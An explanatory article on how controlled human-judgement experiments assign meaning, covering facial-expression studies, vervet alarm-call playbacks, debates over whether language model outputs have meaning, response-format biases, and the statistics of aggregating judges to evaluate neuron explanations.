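# Using controlled human-judgement experiments to interpret what model outputs mean

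## How a judgement experiment assigns a meaning

In a judgement experiment, people look at, read or listen to controlled material and answer a question about it. The researcher treats the answer that most people give as the meaning of the material. Psychologists have long used such experiments to study what facial expressions convey, and ethologists, who study animal behaviour, use a closely related method to study animal calls. Artificial intelligence researchers now use judgement experiments to study models. For example, they ask people what an image classifier's label covers, or what they conclude from the reasoning that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) writes before its answer.

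The method turns the vague question of what something means into a count of answers. This count describes the people who answered, and conclusions about the face, the monkey or the model require further evidence.

### Five steps

Most judgement experiments follow the same scheme:

1. The researcher chooses the stimuli. A stimulus is the image, text or sound that a judge meets in one trial. Some stimuli come from ordinary life. An artificial stimulus is one that the researcher has made or altered for the experiment and that would not occur in that form in ordinary use.
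2. The researcher puts a question to the judges. A judge is a person, or a model standing in for one, who answers a question about a stimulus. In a forced choice the judge must pick one of the options on a list; other formats let judges use their own words.
3. The judges answer. An answer is usually a word or a rating, but it can also be an action, such as running for cover.
4. The researcher aggregates the answers. An answer that more than half of the judges give is the majority response; where none reaches half, there is only a most common answer. Agreement is how far the judges give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. The researcher also compares the result with chance level, the score of a judge who knows nothing relevant, which is 25% with four equally likely options.
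5. The researcher infers a meaning: the stimulus means what the judges took it to mean.

The first four steps yield a table of answers that anyone can check. Most of the trouble lies in the inference at the end.

### Photographs of faces

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, used this method to test whether facial expressions are universal. As the textbook section *Judgement Method* describes it, participants look at still photographs and match the faces to emotion words, often from a fixed list. According to *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on the expression and perception of emotion, Ekman argued from cross-cultural studies that people everywhere can recognize expressions of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and he proposed calling these "basic emotions".

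For example, judges might see a photograph of a scowling face and choose one of six emotion words to describe it. A judge guessing at random would pick "anger" about 17% of the time. If 70 of 100 judges pick "anger", it is the majority response and far above chance, so the researcher concludes that the scowl means anger.

That conclusion depends on what counts as the right answer. The researcher may have decided beforehand that the scowl is the anger face and score the judges against that decision. *Judgement Method* mentions the alternative of comparing the judges' answers with the emotion that the person in the photograph felt. Only this comparison tests anything about that person.

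Many researchers saw little difference between the face that judges call angry and the face that angry people make, because of an assumption that *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes. The usual view is that a small number of discrete emotions each produce a typical pattern of muscle movements, that a still photograph captures the pattern, and that observers recognize it, presumably by matching it against a template. If this is right, the two faces are the same, and it hardly matters how one scores the answers.

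### Alarm calls without a predator

Monkeys cannot pick a word from a list, so ethologists infer what a call means from how monkeys respond to it. Richard Garner tried this in 1890, when he recorded capuchin and rhesus monkeys on a version of Edison's phonograph and played the calls to other monkeys in the zoological gardens of Washington and New York. Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt (2013) write in *Bioacoustic Field Research* that later researchers forgot his work, and they trace the modern method to studies of wild vervet monkeys in Africa.

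The researcher Struhsaker had recorded and analysed 64 hours of vervet calls. He distinguished at least 36 sounds, which in his view carried at least 21 messages and drew at least 18 different responses. Vervets seemed to give different alarm calls for snakes, mammals and birds of prey. Observation alone could not show that listeners used the difference, since a monkey that takes cover after an eagle alarm may have seen the eagle. The ethologist Peter Marler therefore sent Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth to Amboseli, in Kenya, where they played recorded alarm calls with no predator present during 14 months of fieldwork. A vervet typically climbs a tree to escape a leopard, looks up or dives into a bush for an eagle, and scans the ground for a snake, so its reaction shows which predator it expects after hearing a call. The vervets responded appropriately to the calls alone.

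The vervet experiment has all five steps. The recorded call is the stimulus, playing it through a loudspeaker in effect poses the question, the reaction is the answer, and from many such reactions the researcher infers that the call stands for a kind of predator. The experiment improves on the photograph studies in one way, because the vervets' answer is part of the behaviour that the call exists to prompt. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, criticise researchers on faces for relying almost exclusively on verbal labels and rarely measuring what observers do next, even though those researchers' theories hold that expressions exist to prompt behaviour.

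The vervet result also has support from outside the playbacks. In *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, Seyfarth and Cheney (2003) borrow a measure of information from research on conditioning, which here is the probability of an eagle when the call sounds minus the probability of an eagle when it does not. If those probabilities were 0.90 and 0.01 (invented figures), the measure would be 0.89. If they were equal, it would be zero, however strongly listeners responded to the call. Playbacks cannot supply these probabilities, which come from observing the callers. Vervets give eagle alarms almost exclusively to raptors, and raptors rarely elicit any other call.

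California ground squirrels show why this second body of evidence matters. Seyfarth and Cheney report that the squirrels give a "whistle" alarm at any predator that arrives suddenly, hawk or mammal, and a "chatter" alarm at any predator they spot far off. If squirrels bolted when a researcher played a recorded whistle, their response would fit "hawk" and "little time to escape" equally well. To choose between these meanings, the researcher has to find out what makes squirrels whistle.

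### Three things a result might show

When a researcher says that a signal "means" something, the claim may be about how the audience interprets it. Reader meaning is what people take an output to convey, and animal listeners have a counterpart of it. The claim may instead be about what the person or animal producing the signal felt, knew or intended. For a model, it can also be about the signal's role in the model, which is the causes and effects of an output or internal signal inside the model.

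A signal's purpose and the information a listener gets from it can be completely different. Seyfarth and Cheney describe a small frog in Panama whose males call with a "whine" and often add a "chuck". The call evolved to repel rivals and attract females. A bat that hears the call dives because the sound correctly indicates food, although informing bats is not the call's purpose. Seyfarth and Cheney conclude more generally that animals that listen gain information from callers that do not, in the human sense, intend to provide any.

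Listeners' reactions also do not reveal everything that causes a signal. When Marler and colleagues moved a hawk silhouette on a wire above caged roosters, the birds gave many alarm calls if another chicken was near and almost none if they were alone. The presence of an audience is therefore one of the causes of the call. A listener who takes the call to mean "hawk" does well enough without knowing that, and a study of listeners alone would not reveal it.

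### What agreement about a face leaves open

The fullest test of whether judges' answers reveal a producer's state comes from research on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of six emotion categories in adults of several cultures, infants and children, and people blind from birth. It separates studies of how people move their faces during emotion from studies of which emotions observers infer from faces.

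One reference pattern that Barrett and colleagues list for anger combines a lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. They ask whether such patterns are reliable (instances of one emotion go with the same movements) and specific (those movements go only with that emotion). People scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but they also express the same emotion in many other ways, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough, across contexts, individuals and cultures, to diagnose an emotional state.

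An invented example shows how this can be true even when judges agree perfectly. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments. They scowl in 30 of the angry moments and in 90 of the other 900, perhaps because they are concentrating or confused. Scowls are then three times as frequent in anger as elsewhere (30% against 10%), but only 30 of the 120 scowls, a quarter, come from anger. If every judge calls every scowl angry, the judges agree 100% of the time, but three-quarters of their answers are wrong about what the person felt.

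The review is sceptical about the judges too: observers' inferences also vary more than the standard picture allows. According to the *Supplemental Material* to the review, in most studies that supply a context, such as a body posture or a tone of voice, observers interpret the face to fit the context. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* reports a test with photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios. Participants rated the scenarios for 13 emotion categories, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise went with even moderately reliable and specific faces. A separate group rated the photographs, both alone and together with the scenarios, and their inferences changed with the context. So even the reader meaning of a face belongs to the face in a setting, and a bare photograph is one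 setting among others. (Posed faces raise a problem of their own, which belongs with artificial stimuli.)

Defenders of basic emotions can accept much of this. They hold that each emotion has a core pattern, and that separate processes, such as a culture's rules about what to show, modify it. On their account, too, a man may hide his anger behind a smile, and judges who unanimously call him happy will be wrong. Under either theory, a researcher needs a criterion other than the judges' agreement to determine what someone feels.

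### What can serve as a criterion for a model

For a model, a criterion is a fact about the model that researchers measure without the judges and then use to score the judges' answers. Criteria are easier to establish for models than for faces or monkeys, because a researcher can run the same model on thousands of inputs, change one detail and run it again, and often record its internal activity.

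Researchers apply the method to quite different outputs, and each needs its own criterion. One of these outputs, the activation of a feature, is internal to the network. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that researchers interpret as a single unit. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to an input.

| Output | A question for judges | A possible criterion |
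|---|---|---|
| Label from a classifier | Which of these new images will receive this label? | The labels that the classifier assigns to them |
| Activation of a feature | Which of these new inputs will activate the feature? | The activations on those inputs |
| Explanation of a decision | What will the model output in this new case? | The model's output in that case |
| Statement of confidence | How likely is this answer to be correct? | The share of correct answers among all those with the same stated confidence |
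| Reasoning text | Which step led to the final answer? | Whether the answer changes when the researcher alters or removes that step |

The row on explanations covers simulatability, the established term for how well a judge can predict a model's output on a new input. Reasoning text is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer.

The choice of criterion determines which claim an experiment can test. If a model's stated confidence of 90% matches its record of correct answers, a reader can rely on it. To test instead whether the statement reflects anything inside the model, a better criterion would be the probability that the model itself assigns to the answer. Similarly, researchers can use other people's labels for the same photographs to check whether a classifier is right by human standards, but not to learn what in the photographs it responds to.

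### Whether a model's words mean anything

So far, "meaning" has referred to whatever judges report. Philosophers of language usually also want a literal meaning that a reader can get right or wrong. Some deny that a language model's text has a literal meaning. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) retells a parable by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the cable between two people on desert islands and learns to predict their messages without ever having seen the world they write about. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus would never grasp what the words mean.

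Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) offer a different argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have intentions of the right kind. They conclude that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

One of their cases for the first premise closely resembles a judgement experiment. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, and they all take her to mean the equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to deny that she said something true. If so, her word meant the animal, and her listeners' unanimous judgement about what she said was wrong.

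They then argue more generally that no string of letters means anything by itself. Conventions give it a meaning, and the speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The intentions need not be conscious or elaborate; it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains her use of the word.

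Hattangadi and Schoubye's second premise rests on how language models work. A model first cuts text into tokens, fragments that may not match whole words, and represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. Its training then rewards only the prediction of tokens. This part of the argument looks weaker, because the shared list of numbers is only the start of the computation. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the internal activity at "bat" differs between a text about caves and a text about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye can answer that any set of numbers admits many interpretations. That may be so, but their point then no longer depends on the tokens.

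Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen are more hopeful in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They draw on externalism, the doctrine that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In their example, Luke reads and repeats a single sentence, which falsely credits the mathematician Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has no true beliefs about Peano, but he has still said something about him, because his use of the name traces back through other people's use to Peano himself. The words in a model's training data have similar histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

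Critics reply that history is not enough. Saul Kripke, on whose work externalists build, required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not talking about the emperor. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, adds that every encounter with H2O in the history of the word "water" was also an encounter with oxygen, so the history alone cannot explain why the word refers to the compound and not the element. He grants, however, that a model's words could refer if models turned out to have the relevant intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves leave open whether a model could have a very thin intention to belong to a linguistic community.

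There is reader meaning on either view. Hattangadi and Schoubye call something close to it "ersatz meaning". If an ant leaves a trail in the sand that looks like a sentence, a passer-by will read it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattangadi and Schoubye think people read a chatbot's output the same way, and often benefit from doing so. The two views differ on whether judges can be mistaken. For Hattangadi and Schoubye, there is nothing in the output to misunderstand, and the majority response records only how readers interpret the text. For an externalist, a judge who takes "Peano" to name Gödel has made an error, even if all the other judges make it too.

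Neither account gives much support for inferring the producer's state from its output. If models have no communicative intentions, readers cannot recover them. Externalism does not solve this, because Luke's case depends on separating what a word refers to from what its user knows. An externalist may hold that "I am 90% sure" in a model's output is about confidence and still have no evidence of a matching state in the model.

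The role a piece of text plays in a model is a causal question, and neither side's argument affects it. A researcher can delete a step of reasoning text and see whether the answer changes without first deciding whether the text has a literal meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill take a third position, which connects role to meaning. They appeal to conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word gets its meaning from its part in reasoning, so that "and" means what it does because of the inferences people draw with it. If a model's internal states had the right roles, measuring those roles would also measure meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure as "and" whether its ones and zeros stand for high and low voltage or for nothing at all. If they are right, even a complete causal map of a model would not settle what its words are about.

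## How the response options shape the answer

Judges can report an interpretation only in the form that the researcher allows. In research on faces, they have nearly always chosen from a list. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier work) in which 83 of 87 studies of emotion perception used only lists. Lists are popular because judges understand them at once and researchers can score the answers without interpreting them. Other formats take more work but can reveal things that a list would not.

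| Format | What the judge does | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one option from a list | Which listed option fits best | Does not show whether any option fits well |
| Forced choice with "none of these" | Picks an option or rejects them all | Whether the list contains an acceptable answer | Does not show what the missing answer is |
| Free description | Writes a word or a sentence | Interpretations that the researcher did not foresee | Someone has to decide which descriptions count as the same |
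| Rating scale | Scores each option, for example from 1 to 7 | Degrees and mixtures | Judges may use the numbers differently |
| Clicking on a location | Marks a place in an image or text | Which part the judge considers relevant | Does not show what the judge takes that part to mean |

Forced choice and rating scales can make the same opinions look very different. Suppose every judge would rate a face 6 out of 7 for frustration and 5 for anger. If they had to choose between the two words, all of them would choose "frustration". Barrett and colleagues report that in most studies with continuous ratings, people do not see emotion in a face as simply present or absent.

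### One photograph, three majorities

In 1993 the psychologist James Russell showed that the emotion people see in a face can depend on the list of words they choose from. He used an expression that David Matsumoto and Paul Ekman had published in 1988 as a portrayal of anger, and he varied the list. A majority called the face contemptuous with one list, disgusted with another, and frustrated with a third. When the list contained "anger", "frustration" and some other labels, only 12.5% on average chose "anger", the same rate that random guessing among eight words would produce.

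Russell concluded that forced choice can mislead whichever answer is correct. It can produce a consensus on a wrong answer if "contempt", "disgust" and "frustration" are wrong, and it can fail to produce a consensus on the right one if "anger" is right. Barrett and colleagues cite another result from the same work, in which restricting the choice of words led judges to agree that frowning faces showed fear.

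A judge who picks "contempt" in a forced choice is saying that it fits the face better than the other words on the list, but may still think it fits badly. A majority for "contempt" therefore depends on the list as well as the face.

Frustration is closely related to anger, so Russell's judges may have disagreed with Matsumoto and Ekman more about the word than about the face. This defence of the original label does not work for disgust, which Ekman counts as a separate basic emotion with its own expression.

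### The same problem with a feature

The effect is easy to reproduce with a model. For example, a language model might have a feature that responds to legal warnings, such as "Unauthorised entry is an offence and may lead to prosecution". A researcher who does not know this shows 100 judges passages that strongly activate the feature and asks what the passages have in common. The numbers below are invented, and both columns show answers from the same judges, whose opinions do not change.

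| What the judge has in mind | Judges | Choice from "threat, joke, greeting" | Choice from "threat, legal notice, disclaimer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal warning | 65 | Threat | Legal notice |
| A disclaimer | 20 | Threat (12), joke (4), greeting (4) | Disclaimer |
| A threat | 15 | Threat | Threat |
| **Majority response** | | **Threat, 92%** | **Legal notice, 65%** |

The worse list produces more agreement, with 92% choosing "threat", but only 15 of those people thought of a threat to begin with. The others chose it because a legal warning is closer to a threat than to a joke. A researcher who saw only this result might report that the model has a threat detector, and might even use the feature to search for dangerous conversations.

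Implausible wrong options make the remaining option look obvious. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, which introduces a test of emotion perception, gives the example of a cackling display of amusement offered with the labels "amusement", "anger", "sadness" and "boredom". The test therefore uses plausible wrong answers. For the feature, these would include "legal notice" and "disclaimer", but a researcher has to suspect that the feature concerns legal text before thinking of them.

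Suppose the researcher keeps the poor list but adds "none of these". The 20 judges with disclaimers in mind now choose that option, as do 40 of the 65 who think of legal warnings. The other 25 accept "threat" as close enough. "None of these" gets 60% and "threat" drops to 40%. The researcher still does not know what the feature responds to, but now knows that the list is inadequate.

### The defence of forced choice

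In 1994 Russell turned his criticism on the whole body of evidence for universal expressions. Ekman replied the same year that new data decisively answered the question about forced choice. Ekman (1999) returned to the dispute in a handbook chapter, *Facial Expressions*, which offers a logical answer and an experimental one.

In studies from 21 countries, judges chose a word for the emotion in each face from a list of six to ten. The majority chose the intended word for happiness, sadness and disgust in every country. Anger had the weakest result, but the majority still chose the intended word in 18 countries. If words like "fear" and "anger" had nothing to do with the faces, judges might as well have been choosing among nonsense syllables such as "oto", "nim" and "faz", and they would have disagreed widely.

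This shows that the words on the list bear some relation to the faces, but not that they are the right words, since Russell's judges also agreed when they chose "contempt" or "disgust". People can even agree on nonsense words. In experiments with 120 children aged two to ten, psychologists placed a made-up expression among familiar ones, and the children matched it with "pax" or "tolen". They probably worked by elimination, giving the unfamiliar name to the unfamiliar face. Barrett and colleagues report that people choosing a word for each face similarly favor words they have not used in earlier trials, which inflates agreement.

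Ekman's experimental answer is stronger. When researchers let people use their own words, the results resembled those from lists. He points to data that Russell himself had collected from English-speaking Canadians, Greeks and Japanese. Across the three groups and six emotions, the most frequent word matched the intended emotion in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the fear face, which the Japanese judges most often called "surprise". A list cannot have created this pattern, since the judges chose their own words. But the most common answer in a group may fall well short of a majority.

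Frank and Stennett (2001), in *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion*, kept the list of emotion words and added the option "none of these terms are correct". Judges still agreed on the emotions at above-chance rates, but they no longer agreed on incorrect labels. When they saw a novel expression, they chose the new option. Adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern of agreement. Frank and Stennett concede that the original format may have produced artificial agreement and conclude that their modified version appears to fix this.

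Frank and Stennett's result upholds much of the evidence on faces, though Russell's point about the method remains valid. It also doesn't overturn his finding that offering "frustration" drew people away from "anger", because a judge who would have said "frustration" can accept "anger" as good enough and not choose "none". The four words that Frank and Stennett added made no such difference, so the effect of extra words depends on which words they are.

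How often judges choose "none of the above" also depends on what the other options describe. Shuman, Clark-Polner and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion perception from a componential perspective*, showed people 60 short clips of actors expressing five emotions. Depending on the condition, the options described the actor's feelings, the actor's view of the situation, a message to the observer or a likely action. Every list also included "none of the above". In the first study, the 61 participants chose "none" 23% of the time on average. The rate was 1.7% for anger when the options described feelings, and 61% for happiness when they described actions.

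For a second study with 112 new participants, Shuman and colleagues replaced specific statements with more general ones such as "I might run" and "That is dangerous". The average rate of "none" fell to 8%, but the share of intended answers also fell, from 62% to 55%. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in more than one respect, but it suggests that people who would have rejected precise options can accept vague ones without choosing the intended answer. A low rate of "none" is therefore weak evidence that a list of options is good.

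Some image studies include a "cannot tell" option, which lets judges report their own uncertainty. This differs from "none of these", which a judge may need even when quite sure that a passage is, say, a legal warning, because nothing on the list describes it.

### Chance level and the correction for guessing

Researchers who defend forced choice often note that judges score far above chance. *The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* rejects the worry about the format after testing 33 people, whose recognition rates ranged from 68% for fear to 94% for happiness. To see how much of such a score could be luck, researchers can apply a standard correction:

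corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that the judge knows the right answer for a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, succeeding at the chance rate *c*. Accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. With six equally likely options, *c* is 1/6, so the 68% for fear becomes (0.68 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6), or about 62%. A score at chance level becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 100%.

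The simple model leaves out partial knowledge. According to Barrett and colleagues, until recently most experiments offered one pleasant emotion, happiness, among several unpleasant ones. A judge who can tell only that a smile looks pleasant will choose "happiness" every time. The formula gives this judge a score of 100%, even if he cannot tell happiness from pride or gratitude.

Judges may also favour certain words, so Shuman and colleagues compared their results with an empirical chance level, which is how often people chose an option across all the clips, right or wrong. Suppose judges with five options choose "anger" for 40% of all the clips. If they guessed at that rate, they would be right on about 40% of the angry clips, although the theoretical chance level is 20%. If they score 60% on the angry clips, the formula gives 50% with the theoretical level and 33% with the empirical one.

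When judges answer by clicking on an image, the chance level depends on the area of the region that counts as correct. If that region covers a tenth of the image, judges who click at random will hit it 10% of the time. But people tend to click near the middle, so a central region needs a higher baseline, measured empirically.

None of this removes the bias that Russell found. In the invented example, a researcher who expected "threat" would score the first list at 92%, and correcting for guessing among three options lowers this only to 88%. Most of the judges chose the nearest available word rather than guessing, and the formula counts those choices as knowledge.

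### The price of free description

When judges write their own answers, they cannot guess correctly from a short list, and the researcher cannot steer them towards a word. They can also give answers that no list of emotions would include. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a scowl might draw answers like "confused", "hungry" or "wanting to avoid a social interaction". Researchers who ask people what activates a feature often use free description for the same reason.

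Scores usually fall when people answer open questions instead of choosing from a list. *Recognition of Emotions From Facial Point-Light Displays* reports on 37 people who judged faces shown only as points of light, using both formats. Correct answers rose from 37.8% with open questions to 81% with multiple choice for disgust, from 56.8% to 75.7% for anger, and from 93.2% to 100% for surprise. Guessing explains little of the gain for disgust. Even if the list contained only the four emotions tested, correcting for guessing lowers the 81% to 75%, which is still about twice the open score.

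*Words Are a Context for Mental Inference* (Betz, Hoemann and Barrett, 2019) cites an earlier study in which children judged photographs of eyes, scoring 49% when they chose from a list of words and 29% when they used their own. With four words per photograph, as in the standard test, guessing would give an average score of 25%. Corrected for guessing, the list score is 32%, so most of the list's apparent advantage may be luck.

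But the 29% depends on how answers were scored. Betz and colleagues describe the coding scheme behind the children's results, which accepted any answer in the same category as the target (positive, negative, neutral or hostile), so a child who writes a random unpleasant word will often be marked correct. Free description therefore has a chance level too, but researchers can't calculate it from the number of options.

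In their first experiment, Betz and colleagues coded adults' free answers under two schemes. One accepted only the target word and its synonyms in an online thesaurus, and the other used the broader categories from the study of children. Suppose the target is "preoccupied" and someone writes "worried". A strict coder may reject the answer, while a lenient one who treats both words as negative will accept it, along with "disgusted". Two researchers applied each scheme independently and largely agreed, which shows that others could apply the rules consistently, but not which rule is right. Across this experiment and two more with emoji, people reached the expected mental state more often when they were given words to choose from.

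The scoring problem also affects Ekman's reply to Russell. Ekman acknowledges that two of the studies he relies on, one by Izard and one by Boucher and Carlson, give few details about how the researchers sorted people's words into categories. Betz and colleagues cite the Boucher and Carlson study as an example of agreement falling when the list is removed. Both readings can be correct, because "anger" may remain the most common answer in every country while the share of people who give it drops sharply. Ekman's claim about universality depends only on which answer is most common, but a researcher who wants to know how clearly a face conveys anger also needs to know how many people gave that answer.

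A better test can still produce lower scores. In the study of children, the version without a list distinguished more reliably between typically developing children and those with learning disorders. Its scores also did not correlate significantly with verbal ability, whereas scores from the version with a list did. *Facial affect recognition in context in adults with and without TBI*, a study of people with traumatic brain injury, raises a related concern that forced choice may measure how well people can map their thoughts onto the options rather than what they think.

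Researchers can combine the formats to limit these problems. For the legal-warning feature, one group of judges could describe the passages freely. The researcher could then give a second group a list of the most frequent descriptions, plus "none of these". This way, "legal notice" would be on the list even if the researcher hadn't thought of it.

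## How individual answers become a majority verdict

Whatever the response format, judges rarely all agree, so researchers usually use the majority answer. How much more reliable it is than a single judge's answer depends on how often each judge is right and whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Both questions arise only where answers can be checked against a criterion. A researcher who asks people whether a photograph contains a beetle is using their answers to measure what is in the photograph, and those answers have an error rate.

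### Condorcet's condition

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. At 40%, the total is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, which is worse than a single judge.

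Subtracting one judge's accuracy from the majority's shows where the advantage turns into a disadvantage:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) − *p* = *p*(2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is positive only when *p* is above one half and below 1. Larger panels widen the gap between the majority's accuracy and a single judge's, whether *p* is above or below one half. A majority of nine judges is right 90.1% of the time if each judge is right 70% of the time, and 26.7% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

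With more than two options, the most common answer can be correct even though most judges are wrong. If 40% of people choose the right word from a list of six and the rest spread evenly over the other five, each wrong word gets only 12%, and a large panel will almost certainly favour the right one. But if 40% choose the right word and 45% choose the same wrong word, a large panel will almost certainly favour the wrong one. A poor list can make a wrong word this popular, as happened with "threat" for the legal-warning feature.

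### Judges who make the same mistakes

Condorcet's calculation requires independent errors, and people who share a language, an education and a set of instructions seldom satisfy that. Suppose each answer, scored 1 or 0, has variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges is ρ. The average of *n* answers then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, whereas *n* independent judges would bring it down to σ²/*n*. The correlated judges therefore carry only as much information as this number of independent ones:

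effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 80 judges whose answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent judges is 80/(1 + 79 × 0.2), or about 4.8. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, which is 5 here.

The formula describes random scatter. It does not cover errors that most people share, which are worse. Suppose 65% of people mistake a certain cockroach for a beetle. If 101 judges look at the photograph separately, the majority will be right only about one time in a thousand. Adding judges from the same population measures the misconception more precisely but does not remove it. To detect it, the researcher needs judges who know something different, such as entomologists, or a criterion that does not come from judges. A majority of readers can misread a model's reasoning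 text in the same way.

### Rare concepts

When judges look for something rare, most of their majority "yes" verdicts can be wrong, even if the judges are independent and fairly accurate. This matters for research on features because most concepts that a feature might respond to appear in a small share of images.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often paid judges make such mistakes. They recruited the judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The judges saw a concept and 15 photographs and selected the photographs that contained it. In a validation study, nine judges rated each of 600 images for each of ten neurons. The researchers compared the ratings with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated an error rate of about 23%. According to a supplement, they accepted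 only judges in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. But the judges spent only around 15 seconds on a task, or one second per photograph.

Now take 1,000 images, of which 1%, or ten, contain the concept, and suppose judges err 23% of the time on every image. A majority of three is wrong if two or three judges are wrong:

3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³ = 0.134

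The majority therefore accepts about 133 of the 990 images without the concept (990 × 0.134) and about nine of the ten images with it. Roughly 94% of the images it accepts do not contain the concept. Even if all three judges must agree, they will wrongly accept about 12 images and rightly accept fewer than five.

With nine judges, the majority errs when at least five of them do. The probabilities of five to nine errors add up to 0.035, which gives about 35 false positives and about ten true ones. Tripling the panel removes three-quarters of the false positives, but most positive verdicts are still wrong. More careful judges would help a great deal. At an error rate of 13%, three judges would produce about 46 false positives, and nine would produce only about three.

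The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because someone looking for beetles will seldom select a photograph of a lorry. It is too optimistic in another, because it treats the errors as independent. Oikarinen and colleagues also fitted a model in which the error rate differs between images, following a beta distribution with parameters 0.75 and 2.5. The average is still 23%, but most images are easy and some mislead almost everyone. That distribution implies a correlation of 1/(0.75 + 2.5 + 1), or about 0.24, between two judges' errors, so that nine judges count as about three. Applied to the 990 images without the concept, it gives very different numbers:

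| Judges | False positives, same error rate on every image | False positives, error rate varies by image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 228 |
| 3 | 133 | 184 |
| 9 | 35 | 150 |
| No limit | 0 | 123 |

The last figure in the table comes from the roughly 12% of images that more than half of all judges would get wrong under the fitted distribution. It is only a rough guide, because some ImageNet labels are wrong and some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct answers. But it shows how much of the benefit of a large panel depends on judges making their errors independently.

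### Why the strongest images are not enough

Researchers could avoid much of the rare-concept problem by showing judges only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this is perhaps the most common test of an explanation. People say whether the proposed concept describes each highly activating input, and the explanation's score is the share of those inputs that it describes.

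That score is a form of recall, the share of the neuron's strong activations that the explanation would have predicted. It does not measure how often the concept appears without activating the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 photographs of golden retrievers out of 50,000 images, 6,000 of which show dogs. The explanation "dog" gets a perfect score because it describes all 100 photographs, even though the neuron activates on fewer than 2% of the dog images. "Animal" or even "photograph" would also get a perfect score.

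Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly also hides what it does at moderate activations. One neuron in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues activates for both trains and invertebrates. If its strongest images were all trains, the explanation "train" would seem adequate.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use the correlation, across the whole dataset, between the neuron's activation on each image and whether the concept is present, recorded as 1 or 0. They standardize both sets of values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then average the product of the two standardized values over all images. The correlation is high only if the neuron activates where the concept is present and not where it is absent. For the invented retriever neuron, if activation is either on or off, "golden retriever" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.12.

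The rare-concept problem returns with this target, because the labels must also cover ordinary images. In the example with ten true images in 1,000, a neuron that activated on exactly those ten would have a correlation of 1 with correct labels. The measured correlation would be 0.21 if the labels were majority votes of three judges, and 0.45 if they were votes of nine.

At $0.004 per rating, collecting three ratings for each of 50,000 images costs $600 for one neuron paired with one explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about a million dollars.

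### Choosing which images to show

A random sample costs less but wastes most of the judges' time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a sample of 180 contains about two examples on average, and about one sample in six contains none.

Importance sampling draws informative images more often and gives them less weight in the average to correct for this. An image that was 20 times as likely to be drawn as it would have been under random drawing counts one-twentieth as much. The estimate is still right on average and varies less from sample to sample. In theory, the best scheme draws each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation, which is the absolute product of its two standardized values.

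The researcher knows the activations in advance but not the concept labels, since obtaining them is the purpose of the study. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the labels with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They take 80% of the sampling probability from the SigLIP-guided scheme and 20% from random drawing. This mix gives every image some chance of selection and prevents any image from receiving more than five times its normal weight. They report that the technique reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

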